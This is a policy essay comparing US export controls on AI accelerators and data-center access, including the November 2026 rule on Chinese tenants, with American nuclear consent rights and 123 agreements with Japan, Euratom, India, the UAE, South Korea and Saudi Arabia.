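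Suppose a company headquartered in Switzerland, with no Chinese owners, rents all 10,000 accelerators in Johor and trains a model to break into power-grid computers. The new control on data centers does not apply, because neither the company nor its parent is headquartered in a listed country. Older sections of the EAR restrict some uses by anyone, such as developing biological or chemical weapons, but they would help little against a model that was dangerous in other ways, or one built as a general assistant that turned out to be good at attacking power grids.

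Unlike the Swiss company, a Chinese weather service that rents 800 H100s to forecast typhoons needs a license, though BIS might well grant it.

### Controls on users and controls on acts

The three cases come out this way because the rule depends mainly on who the customer is. Nuclear consent depends mainly on what the holder does. A rule closer to the nuclear model might require approval for any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on US-controlled chips abroad, whoever was responsible for it. The two approaches would often disagree:

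| Customer and work | Approval under the November 2026 rule | Approval under a rule on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company trains a very large model on 10,000 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss company trains a very large model on 10,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Chinese weather service uses 800 H100s for forecasts | Yes | No |
| Chinese retailer uses 5,000 H100s for recommendations | No | No |
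| Shanghai company trains a smaller model on 700 H100s | No | No |

Use also matters under the chip rule, since the size of the rented computing power and the exemption for recommender systems both concern what the customer is doing. Identity also matters in nuclear decisions. In 1978, US officials worried less about plutonium in Britain because Britain already had bombs. But they considered this only after Japan had asked for approval, which it had to do because its utility wanted to send fuel abroad for reprocessing. Identity therefore affects whether the United States approves a nuclear request, while under the chip rule it usually determines whether anyone has to make a request.

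A rule about customers has practical advantages. A data center can check where a company is headquartered before signing a lease, but it may have no reliable way to learn what the company is computing. Reprocessing produces plutonium, which anyone can recognize as dangerous, whereas developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it. BIS also says it is worried about particular governments, and on that view a French company's large training run is not the problem. Requiring US approval for that run too would provoke allies for a benefit that US officials do not claim to need.

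The same choice has disadvantages. A company can move its headquarters or hide behind an intermediary more easily than a utility can disguise a reprocessing plant. The rule also does nothing about dangers unconnected to the listed countries. Finally, it puts host states in an awkward position. A government that restricted large training runs could tell every foreign investor that the same rule applied to all of them, but under this rule Malaysia has to explain to China, its largest trading partner, why Chinese companies need American permission to use a data center in Johor when Swiss companies do not.

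A control on Chinese customers is a fairly direct way for the United States to slow China's development of AI. But it covers only part of the problem if the purpose is to stop people from training dangerous models on American chips, and the nuclear model would be a better guide for that.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and, according to Johnson, cited it as authority for issuing the rule without first inviting comments. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The act exempts BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over agency rules, though a company could still argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers.

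Such a company would first point out that BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and that many members of the House evidently thought controlling it required a new law. The company could add that a data center uses its chips by renting them out, and that this use does not change when a new tenant arrives, just as a hotel's use does not change when a new guest checks in.

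BIS can answer that it requires a license for the transfer of the chip and has not regulated the service. The 2018 act, like the EAR, defines an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. Wiley Rein supports this reading to some extent, concluding that the rule "materially narrows the scope of the carve-out" but does not entirely overturn the earlier position. The House bill is also ambiguous evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power rather than to create a new one.

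These arguments are strong when an exporter ships a new chip that it knows will serve a Shanghai company, because a shipment is plainly an export and BIS has long been able to restrict exports according to their use. BIS's authority is more doubtful when a data center takes on a Chinese tenant for chips it already has, because BIS must then treat the new tenancy as a change of use. Its authority is weakest over data centers that were serving Chinese companies before November 19. If such a data center continues the lease, neither the user nor the use changes, and it is hard to identify any transfer that would need a license. That may be why BIS warned these data centers of future export restrictions.

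The same doubt applies to the rule's claims about the legality of past service, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. An operator accused of breaking the rules by renting to a Chinese company in 2024 would have an obvious defense in the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The question matters even if BIS never prosecutes anyone, because banks and chip suppliers may be reluctant to deal with a data center whose past business the US government has called unlawful.

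### How others responded

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury and Commerce had been quarreling in public over Megaspeed, and Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late. The rule was written during this quarrel, and some of its unclear passages may be the result of haste.

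Much of the early discussion for the chip and cloud industries concerned compliance. Morrison Foerster said some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries. It advised operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and to raise concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations.

China objected immediately. A commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). The European Community made essentially the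 same complaint about long-arm jurisdiction in 1982, though China's own rare-earth controls weaken its position in making it.

The host states were more cautious. Singapore said little at first, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that it was reviewing the controls. About a week after the rule came out, Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). That advice did not commit Malaysia to enforcing the wider rule against Chinese tenants.

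## Approval case by case and approval in advance

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS decides case by case whether the Johor data center may serve its Shanghai customer, while the exemption for American companies works as *advance consent*, a single approval that covers a class of future acts.

An origin state that gives advance consent formally keeps its right, but the recipient no longer has to ask for approval each time. Officials who object must notice the problem themselves and then withdraw the consent. The United States has given Japan, Euratom and India advance consent to reprocessing, despite the argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required a separate decision each time.

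### Japan, from 99 tonnes to 30 years

In April 1977, when Japan was about to open its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and pressed other countries to hold back too. The Tokai plant could process 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Under the 1968 cooperation agreement, Japan could reprocess US-supplied fuel there only if both governments agreed that inspectors could safeguard it effectively, and the United States withheld its agreement.

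The two governments settled in September 1977. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of US-origin fuel over two years, and it postponed a plant that would have turned the plutonium into powder for making fuel. If the fuel resembled what TEPCO sent to Britain a year later, 99 tonnes would have contained almost 500 kilograms of plutonium. Washington then extended the approval several times for limited quantities or periods. In October 1981 the Reagan administration let Tokai run at full capacity until the end of 1984.

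By then the policy had changed. According to Greenberg, Reagan announced in July 1981 that the United States would not hinder reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programs where it posed no proliferation risk. The first long-term consents, for Sweden and Norway in 1984, were limited to two plants, La Hague in France and Sellafield (formerly Windscale) in Britain, both in countries that already had nuclear weapons. They did not cover the return of any separated plutonium to Sweden or Norway.

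The agreement with Japan, in force from July 17, 1988, went much further. Its main text contains the consent rights that the 1978 act requires, and a separate implementing agreement gives that consent in advance for the whole term. Japan could reprocess on its own territory, including at plants not yet built. Kerr and Nikitin add that a separate approval, effective that October, allowed Japan to ship plutonium home from Europe by sea for 30 years. The first large cargo under that approval, about 1.5 tonnes from France, reached Japan in January 1993.

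Japan had planned to use the plutonium about as fast as it separated it. But its Monju fast reactor, which was meant to run on plutonium, shut down after a coolant leak in 1995. Plutonium fuel came into use slowly in ordinary reactors, and nearly all of those closed for years after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The stock grew from about 11 tonnes at the end of 1993 to about 47 tonnes at the end of 2017, most of it stored in Britain and France. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for nearly 6,000 bombs.

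Deciding each request separately would probably have let Washington prevent this only in part. Japan's utilities had signed their large European contracts in the 1970s, and even the Carter administration approved the shipments it was asked about. But case-by-case review would have given later administrations repeated occasions to ask what the plutonium was for. The 1988 consent had no limit on quantity, so the collapse of Japan's plans for using the plutonium did not trigger a new decision.

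The United States kept a power to suspend its consent, for example if Japan left the Non-Proliferation Treaty or seriously breached its safeguards agreement. Greenberg considers the power practically unworkable. The text reserves it for "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern", so a growing stock of plutonium under full IAEA inspection would be unlikely to qualify. The text also requires a decision at the highest levels of government and limits any suspension to the minimum extent and time needed to deal with the case "in a manner acceptable to the parties", which include Japan.

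When the agreement's 30-year term ended in July 2018, neither government terminated it, and it now continues until one of them does. This gives Washington a second way out, on six months' notice, but using it would end the basis for nuclear trade with a close ally. US officials had reportedly been urging Japan to reduce its plutonium stock, and two weeks after the term ended, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission promised not to let it grow. Ordinary diplomacy thus secured a promise for which the suspension clause was too extreme a tool. The stock has fallen only slightly since, to about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024.

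### Euratom and the annual waiver

Euratom never accepted a US veto over reprocessing, which Japan accepted and later had waived. Under Euratom's older agreements with the United States, members could reprocess American fuel inside the Community without US consent. The 1978 act made a veto a condition of further exports, but it exempted Euratom for two years and let the President extend the exemption by 12 months at a time.

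The Europeans saw this as an attempt to rewrite a bargain both sides had already made. They had their own inspectors as well as the IAEA's, and France and Britain were building up a reprocessing business with customers as far away as Japan. Talks dragged on for well over a decade. From 1980 to 1995, four presidents signed 16 successive orders extending the exemption.

The president formally made a new decision each year, but Euratom could count on a favorable one because no president wanted to cut off most of Western Europe over a policy its governments openly rejected. Case-by-case review can therefore become a standing permission without anyone granting one, as it had for retransfers before 1978.

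The old Euratom agreement expired at the end of 1995, and its successor took effect on April 12, 1996. Greenberg calls the new agreement the last step in dismantling the 1978 controls. The Japanese agreement at least stated the consent rights before granting consent, whereas Article 8 of the Euratom agreement authorizes reprocessing for 30 years at any plant Euratom designates. The 30 years ended in April 2026, and Kerr and Nikitin list the agreement as renewing automatically for five years at a time.

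### India's two dedicated plants

India was an unlikely candidate for advance consent because it has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But after decades of disputes with Washington over spent fuel at its Tarapur power station, it refused to sign a new agreement without a right to reprocess.

The 2008 US-Indian agreement gave consent in principle to reprocessing. Before India could reprocess, it had to build a new national plant under IAEA safeguards, and the two governments had to agree on procedures for running it. They signed procedures for two plants on July 30, 2010. US officials may visit the plants and receive information about their physical protection. Congress had 30 days of session to reject the arrangement and did not. If India wants to reprocess fuel from US-supplied reactors at a third plant, the two governments need another arrangement, which must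 also go to Congress.

The United States can use its power to suspend reprocessing more easily with India than with Japan. It may do so if it decides that continued reprocessing would significantly increase the risk of proliferation or threaten its national security, even if India has not broken a treaty. But it must consult India first, and if a suspension lasts more than six months, the two governments are to discuss compensation for lost electricity and broken contracts. No American company has yet built a power reactor under the 2008 agreement, so these terms remain untested.

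The Indian consent is closer in scope to Sweden's than to Euratom's, because it names a few plants and keeps the material apart from India's weapons program. It still set a precedent. Varnum, in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, calls the blanket consents to Euratom, Japan and India problematic because other countries, such as South Korea, then sought the same treatment.

### What advance consent buys and what it costs

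Approval in advance gives the recipient predictability. Japan began building its second, much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes a year and completion originally due in 1997. The operator has postponed completion more than two dozen times. A company would be reckless to begin such a project if a foreign government could refuse permission in any year to reprocess the fuel.

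Approval in advance also benefits the origin state. In exchange for long-term consent, Japan accepted the 1978 act's controls, which were wider than those in its older agreement and also covered plutonium storage. US officials also hoped that the United States would have more influence as a reliable partner than as an unpredictable one. Richard Kennedy, Reagan's ambassador for nuclear affairs, presented the new arrangements to Congress in 1982 as a way to implement US consent rights.

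The main drawback of approval in advance is that the supplier no longer has a routine chance to refuse. An official who receives a request can delay it, ask for more information or approve only part of it without causing a diplomatic crisis. In 1977, the United States used case-by-case approval to limit how much spent fuel Japan could reprocess at Tokai and to postpone a related plant. After the 1988 agreement gave Japan approval in advance, the United States would have had to accuse an ally of something exceptional to get the same result.

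Greenberg concludes that the United States retains little control over reprocessing in Japan and Euratom. This is mostly right for Japan, because the United States gave up a power it had used. The loss is smaller than it looks for Euratom, because the United States had never held a veto over reprocessing there, and 16 annual waivers suggest that it would not have used one.

### Approving a data center once

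The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given advance approvals since 2007, when it created the *validated end user* program. A validated end user is a company that officials have vetted so that suppliers can ship it listed items without a license for each shipment. The program at first served factories and laboratories in China, and later in India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centers in any country where advanced accelerators needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5.

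To apply, a data center has to list its current and potential customers, describe its guards and cybersecurity, explain how much computing its various uses require, and show how it will keep Chinese equipment out of its supply chain. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviews the application. BIS expected only about ten applications.

After approval, the operator must admit US officials for on-site reviews and report twice a year on its chip inventory, its customers and what they use the computing power for. It may move chips between its own approved sites, but it needs separate permission to send them to another country. BIS may forbid it to provide computing power above a set threshold to companies or countries of concern. Officials can therefore rule out some customers and computing jobs in advance and learn about the others afterward, without approving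 each one.

This program is also closer to a 123 agreement than most chip controls are. Officials consider whether the host government has given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, and a company that wants the status is told to have its government contact Washington. But the assurances support one company's application and do not bind every data center in the country.

### Country tiers and company-wide approvals

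Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule would have made advance approval central to a worldwide system. It divided countries into three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could get accelerators for use in those countries with few limits. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle tier with limits on quantity.

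For each middle-tier country, the limit on ordinary licenses was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s per customer per year did not count toward it. Companies could avoid the country limit by obtaining one of two kinds of validated status:

- A *universal* validated end user had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. As the official notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* explains, its data centers would receive a single authorization. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
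- A *national* validated end user could be based in any country outside the embargoed group and needed a separate approval for each country where it built. Its own limit rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, both kinds had to show a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, or at least a credible plan to meet them.

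Under this system, the Malaysian company's 10,000 accelerators in the Johor example would have used a fifth of the country's allowance, unless the company qualified for national status. Microsoft, with universal status, could have built next door without a license for each shipment. The limits on quantity resemble the 99-tonne limit at Tokai. They would have let an origin state approve a class of acts in advance and keep a say over the class's growth, a say that was missing from the Japanese consent of 1988.

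*Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* gives May 15, 2025 as the date when companies were due to start complying with most of the rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule that same week, so nobody found out how well it would work.

### A license for H200s in China

The January 2026 rule returned to case-by-case decisions, this time for exports to China. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, at 15,824 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the B200 does not. The chips must also be exported from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States before going to China.

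Case-by-case review is available only to exporters who supply a long set of certifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires them to show that:

- American customers will not face delays, and chip factories will not divert capacity from them to fill Chinese orders
- total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what US customers have received
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no prohibited party will get remote access
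- the buyer has adequate physical security and screens its customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment

The exporter must also list any remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS authorizes it. This condition is a consent right over what the chips produce, much like the US claim on plutonium. It depends on a promise in a license application, so it does not need the classification for model weights that BIS later abolished.

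Officials review each application individually, examining the buyer, the quantity of chips and a list of users. Once the chips arrive, the listed users can run whatever they like within the conditions without further approval. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year.

### Withdrawing approval after delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has shown that it can take back an advance approval. Samsung and SK hynix had validated end-user status for their factories in China. Samsung's status covered nearly everything subject to US rules that its Xi'an factory needed to make memory chips, except the most advanced lithography equipment. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, removed both companies and an Intel subsidiary in Dalian from the list, effective December 31. The notice gave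 no reason beyond the End-User Review Committee's decision.

Washington then reportedly gave Samsung and SK hynix approvals for 2026 that they would have to renew each year. In four months, and without a breach, the companies had gone from advance consent like Japan's in 1988 to repeated short-term approvals like the Tokai extensions. This power is far stronger than the one in the nuclear suspension clauses. It also makes an approval less valuable to the company that holds it, because companies have to plan factories and data centers over much longer than four months.

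But the revocation concerned future deliveries. The factories kept the machines they already had. The same is true of most chip approvals, as the following comparison shows:

| Approval | What officials can withdraw | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data center with validated status (2024) | The status, in whole or in part | No duty to switch them off |
| Company-wide status under the AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | The status, in whole or in part | No duty to switch them off |
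| License to send H200s to China (January 2026) | The license, for chips not yet shipped | Conditions on users and weights continue |
| Exemption for US-headquartered operators (November 2026) | The exemption, by changing the rule | They stay, but large Chinese tenants need a license |
| License to serve a Chinese tenant (November 2026) | The license | Service might have to stop |

The last row is the most important, but the law behind it is unsettled. Export regulations allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. This plainly works for chips still in a warehouse. But if BIS licenses the Johor data center to serve the Shanghai company and changes its mind six months later, the operator could argue that the transfer took place on the first day of the lease, leaving nothing to revoke. BIS evidently disagrees. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers already serving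 Chinese companies need a license to *continue* those services, which implies that each further period of service requires approval. BIS could avoid the argument by issuing licenses that expire after, say, six months.

The exemption for American operators has a different weakness. It depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so no official reviews the company or grants it a status that could be revoked. The exemption also does not require the promise to admit inspectors that a validated end user signs. Washington can more easily reach an exempt company in other ways, because its executives and assets are in the United States. If a foreign company bought it, the exemption would not cover its next shipment.

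Withdrawing consent could achieve more with chips than with plutonium. If the United States had suspended its consent to Japan in 2017, the suspension would have stopped further separation, but the 47 tonnes of plutonium would still have existed. A data center works continuously, so if its license ended a year into a lease, the tenant would keep any model it had trained but lose the remaining years of computing. That advantage depends on the operator obeying, because nothing in the approvals would stop the chips from running.

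### Thousands of jobs a day

Data centers divide their work into *jobs*, programs that each run on some of the chips for minutes, hours or weeks. If the 10,000 accelerators in Johor ran 5,000 jobs a day and each job needed its own US approval, the operator would have to file 5,000 applications a day. BIS estimates that an application takes 29.7 minutes to prepare, so the filings would take about 2,475 hours a day, the work of more than 300 full-time employees. In the early 2020s BIS handled roughly 40,000 license applications a year from all industries. This data center alone would submit that many every eight days, and most of the jobs would be over long before anyone read their applications.

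Approving each job would be even less practical for running finished models, since a popular service answers millions of requests a day. No data center could operate that way, and nobody has seriously proposed it. Even ordinary factories find it burdensome to license each shipment. When BIS removed the two memory makers and Intel's subsidiary from the validated list, it expected 1,000 extra applications a year, or nearly one a day for each company.

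It doesn't follow that advance consent to everything is the only alternative. Nuclear officials never approved individual fuel rods or hours of operation at Tokai. They approved a quantity of fuel over a period. For a data center, officials could choose a similarly large unit:

- **The tenant.** The November 2026 rule roughly does this for large Chinese customers. Even a busy operator may have only a few dozen such customers.
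- **The large training run.** A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy all 10,000 chips in Johor for about 290 days, so the data center could start at most one or two a year. Approval for each is entirely practicable, provided that someone can tell a large run from a collection of small ones.
- **The period.** Officials could approve a data center's general business for a year, with reports on its customers, and decide again at the end. The validated end user program already collects the reports but sets no regular date for a new decision.

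Case-by-case and advance approval could work together. Small jobs would run under a standing approval, while a new Chinese tenant or a very large training run would need separate approval. Developers could apply months before they needed the chips, as TEPCO applied before its storage pool was full.

Delay costs more for computing than for spent fuel. A fuel assembly can sit in a pool for ten years and still contain nearly all its plutonium. Ten thousand accelerators rented at $2 an hour each cost $480,000 a day, so a 75-day wait with the chips idle would cost $36 million, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. Data center operators will therefore press for approval in advance even harder than Japanese utilities did. Officials who want to keep case-by-case approval for the largest runs will have to decide quickly.

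## Why recipient governments accept conditions

No law requires a foreign government to sign a 123 agreement, and the Malaysian company in Johor could have tried to fill its data center with Chinese chips. The usual explanation is that recipients accept US conditions in exchange for supply. This explanation holds only if the recipient needs the item, no rival sells an equally good one on easier terms, and the supplier would rather lose the sale than drop the condition.

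In nuclear trade, the American threat to give up a sale is believable when the condition in dispute is one of the nine in Section 123. Only Congress can agree to drop one, so American negotiators can truthfully say they have no power to waive the consent rights. They have more freedom over terms the law does not prescribe. They can ease the conditions by giving consent in advance, as they did for Japan, or ask for more than the law requires.

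The best-known extra demand is the *gold standard*, a promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing. It goes further than a consent right because it applies to uranium from any supplier. Members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Of the 26 US agreements in force, only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet the standard (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*).

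### What the UAE gave up in 2009

The UAE renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing in an April 2008 policy paper, before it had an agreement with the United States. The 123 agreement that took effect in December 2009 made the promise binding. It bars enrichment and reprocessing plants on UAE territory and allows the United States to end cooperation if the UAE breaks that promise.

Later that month, the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium, which had beaten a French group and an American-Japanese one. The agreement still mattered to the sale because the Korean reactor was based on an American design and Westinghouse supplied parts of it. But the UAE could have chosen the French reactors, which would have involved less US technology, so it probably did not sign only to get equipment. It also wanted US political backing for a nuclear program just across the Gulf from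 Iran's.

The UAE gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. An enrichment plant makes no commercial sense for four reactors, and the agreement lets the UAE send its spent fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing. The UAE can also ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another country in the region better terms.

The UAE had already decided it could do without what it gave up, so its case is weak evidence that recipients will make valuable concessions in exchange for supply.

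### South Korea asks for Japan's terms

South Korea wanted a reprocessing plant, but in the 1970s the United States had enough influence there to prevent it from getting one. In 1976, South Korea dropped plans to buy a plant from France after US officials threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and suggested that the alliance was at risk.

In talks that began in 2010, South Korea asked for the same treatment as Japan. It had more than 20 reactors, and their spent-fuel pools were filling up. US officials resisted, partly because they were pressing North Korea to give up enrichment and reprocessing, which the two Koreas had jointly renounced in 1992. When the old agreement neared its end in 2014, the United States and South Korea extended it by two years, which suggests that neither was ready to let it lapse.

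South Korea sought advance consent to enrich uranium and to reprocess US spent fuel but could not get it, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean* (Kim, 2026). The agreement that took effect in November 2015 instead allowed South Korea to enrich uranium to less than 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments agreed.

Some of South Korea's reactors came from the United States, which therefore had a veto over the fuel used in them. South Korea could buy enriched uranium from Europe or Russia, but that would not have removed the veto.

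The US position changed in November 2025. After a summit between Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump, the two governments published a joint fact sheet in which the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. At the same summit, South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States.

The talks have moved slowly since. A US delegation opened formal negotiations on the summit's security and economic commitments in Seoul on June 2, 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). By July, the working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were in difficulty and well behind expectations, according to *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026). In mid-September, the two governments were still discussing how to revise the 123 agreement (The Korea Times, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit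 agreements*, 2026). They are negotiating the scope of a Korean enrichment program, which will not use US technology.

South Korea improved its position by becoming a supplier itself rather than by finding another one. The United States wants to build many reactors after decades of building very few, and South Korean companies have recent experience. In October 2026 a US official in Seoul called their participation in the American and global expansion almost mandatory (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). Even so, the United States had only supported a process toward enrichment and reprocessing, and a year after the fact sheet South Korea still had no general permission to do either.

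### Saudi Arabia's route to enrichment

Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade against both parts of the gold standard. The two energy ministers signed an agreement on July 20 and 22, 2026, according to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, and it contains neither. The Arms Control Association (2026) sets out the main terms on enrichment:

- Uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a joint study lasting two years.
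- If a plant in Saudi Arabia uses US technology, it may enrich uranium only to 5 percent. The two governments could raise the limit to 20 percent after a second study.
- They will also consult about transferring enrichment technology, which the United States has never supplied to a country without nuclear weapons.

The higher limit would be a serious step because, by Holdren's method, enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to make bomb material, compared with 71 percent for reactor fuel.

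The US keeps its consent right under this text, but the text also spells out in advance how the partner might get approval, which Menton points out is unusual for a 123 agreement. She considers this concession gratuitous for a country with no operating reactor.

Other terms are in two confidential letters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States might build and run a "black box" enrichment plant, whose centrifuges Saudi staff could not examine. It also reported that if the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. Critics see this as a promise of eventual enrichment, but if the report is right, a ten-year wait would be stricter than usual. An ordinary 123 agreement would not stop a country from enriching non-US uranium with non-US equipment at any time. The wait would still be far weaker than the UAE's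 permanent ban.

| | UAE (2009) | South Korea (2015) | Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned on its territory | Below 20 percent, if both governments agree through a commission | Up to 5 percent, and possibly 20, if both governments agree after joint studies |
| US enrichment technology | None | None | Possible after the study |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Already in force | Not required |

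### Special safeguards for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors would carry out the agreement, and the agency's board must approve it before any nuclear cooperation begins.

The agreement applies to "covered sites", where the two countries work together. All enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication under the 123 agreement must take place there. Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia must describe each building and its contents, report nuclear imports from the United States, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It must update this information every year. Inspectors can visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and take environmental samples.

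Inspection is weak outside the covered sites, where a hidden enrichment plant would probably be. Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors would have no right to visit undeclared locations and would get no information about activities such as uranium mining that Saudi Arabia did alone. If a visit to a covered site left a question unanswered, the two governments would only have to consult the agency about how to resolve it.

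Menton points out that every US partner except Argentina and Brazil has accepted the Additional Protocol, and those two have their own regional inspection system. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had wrongly suggested that only two partners had accepted the protocol when he defended the omission.

### The argument in Washington

The U.S. administration presents its nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia mainly as a commercial opportunity. In the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright promises decades of work for American companies and the highest standards of non-proliferation. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. Wright has also said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country that does not yet have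 a reactor.

A second argument is that Saudi Arabia could find a worse partner. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race*, which criticizes the deal, reports weapons expert David Albright's view that US involvement might be better than a program with a country such as Pakistan. The United States would at least have influence over any enrichment.

Opponents cite Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's 2018 statement that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". They add that other countries will want the same terms. The UAE can invoke its renegotiation clause, and Iran will be harder to persuade to give up enrichment if its neighbor may have it within a few years. In July, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) already used the Saudi terms to demand better terms for Seoul.

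The objection about inspections seems stronger than the one about enrichment. The United States can still refuse to allow enrichment under the agreement, at least for its own material and technology, but it has given up its best chance to get wider access for inspectors. The commercial case is also less certain than Wright suggests. "Qualified suppliers" can include any company that both governments accept, and the Arms Control Association notes that US officials made similar promises about the 2008 agreement with India, which has not yet led to a reactor sale.

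President Trump announced on July 23 that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognized Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. He sent it to Congress unchanged on August 24, starting a review that lasts 90 days of session.

House Democrats introduced a resolution in September to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal. Zengerle's *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported their concerns. Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey followed with a joint resolution on October 15 (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On December 1 they expected a Senate vote within about a week. The resolution was unlikely to pass both houses, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US senators expect vote soon on bid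 to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). If it did pass, Trump could veto it, and opponents of the deal would need two-thirds of each house to override him.

The review was still open in early December. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute, forecast that the agreement would take effect later that month. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop the deal or add restrictions. Congress could, for example, attach conditions to export licenses, as it did with China.

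### What Russia and China sell

Supporters of the Saudi deal argue that buyers will go to Russia or China if the United States insists on strict terms. The International Energy Agency reported in early 2025 that 48 of the 52 reactors begun worldwide since 2017 were of Russian or Chinese design. Russia's state company, Rosatom, can offer a package of construction, loans and fuel, and it is building plants in Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh. Menton agrees that rival suppliers have not historically asked for the same assurances as the United States.

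Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. It therefore has alternatives to American reactors for generating electricity, though the South Korean bidder might need US permission to export American-derived technology.

Rival suppliers have been much less willing to sell enrichment technology. Russia and China both cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear matters, but neither has supplied it with that technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines have called since 2011 for the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement before any such sale. The guidelines are not binding, but Rosatom has a commercial reason to follow them. It prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would need less of that fuel.

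Saudi Arabia had easier terms available for a reactor but no known offer of enrichment without conditions. It still got the United States to drop demands that successive administrations had made for years. The most likely reason is that Washington wanted the deal for other purposes, including selling reactors, keeping China and Russia out, and building closer relations with Riyadh. Saudi negotiators knew that the United States would lose those benefits if it walked away.

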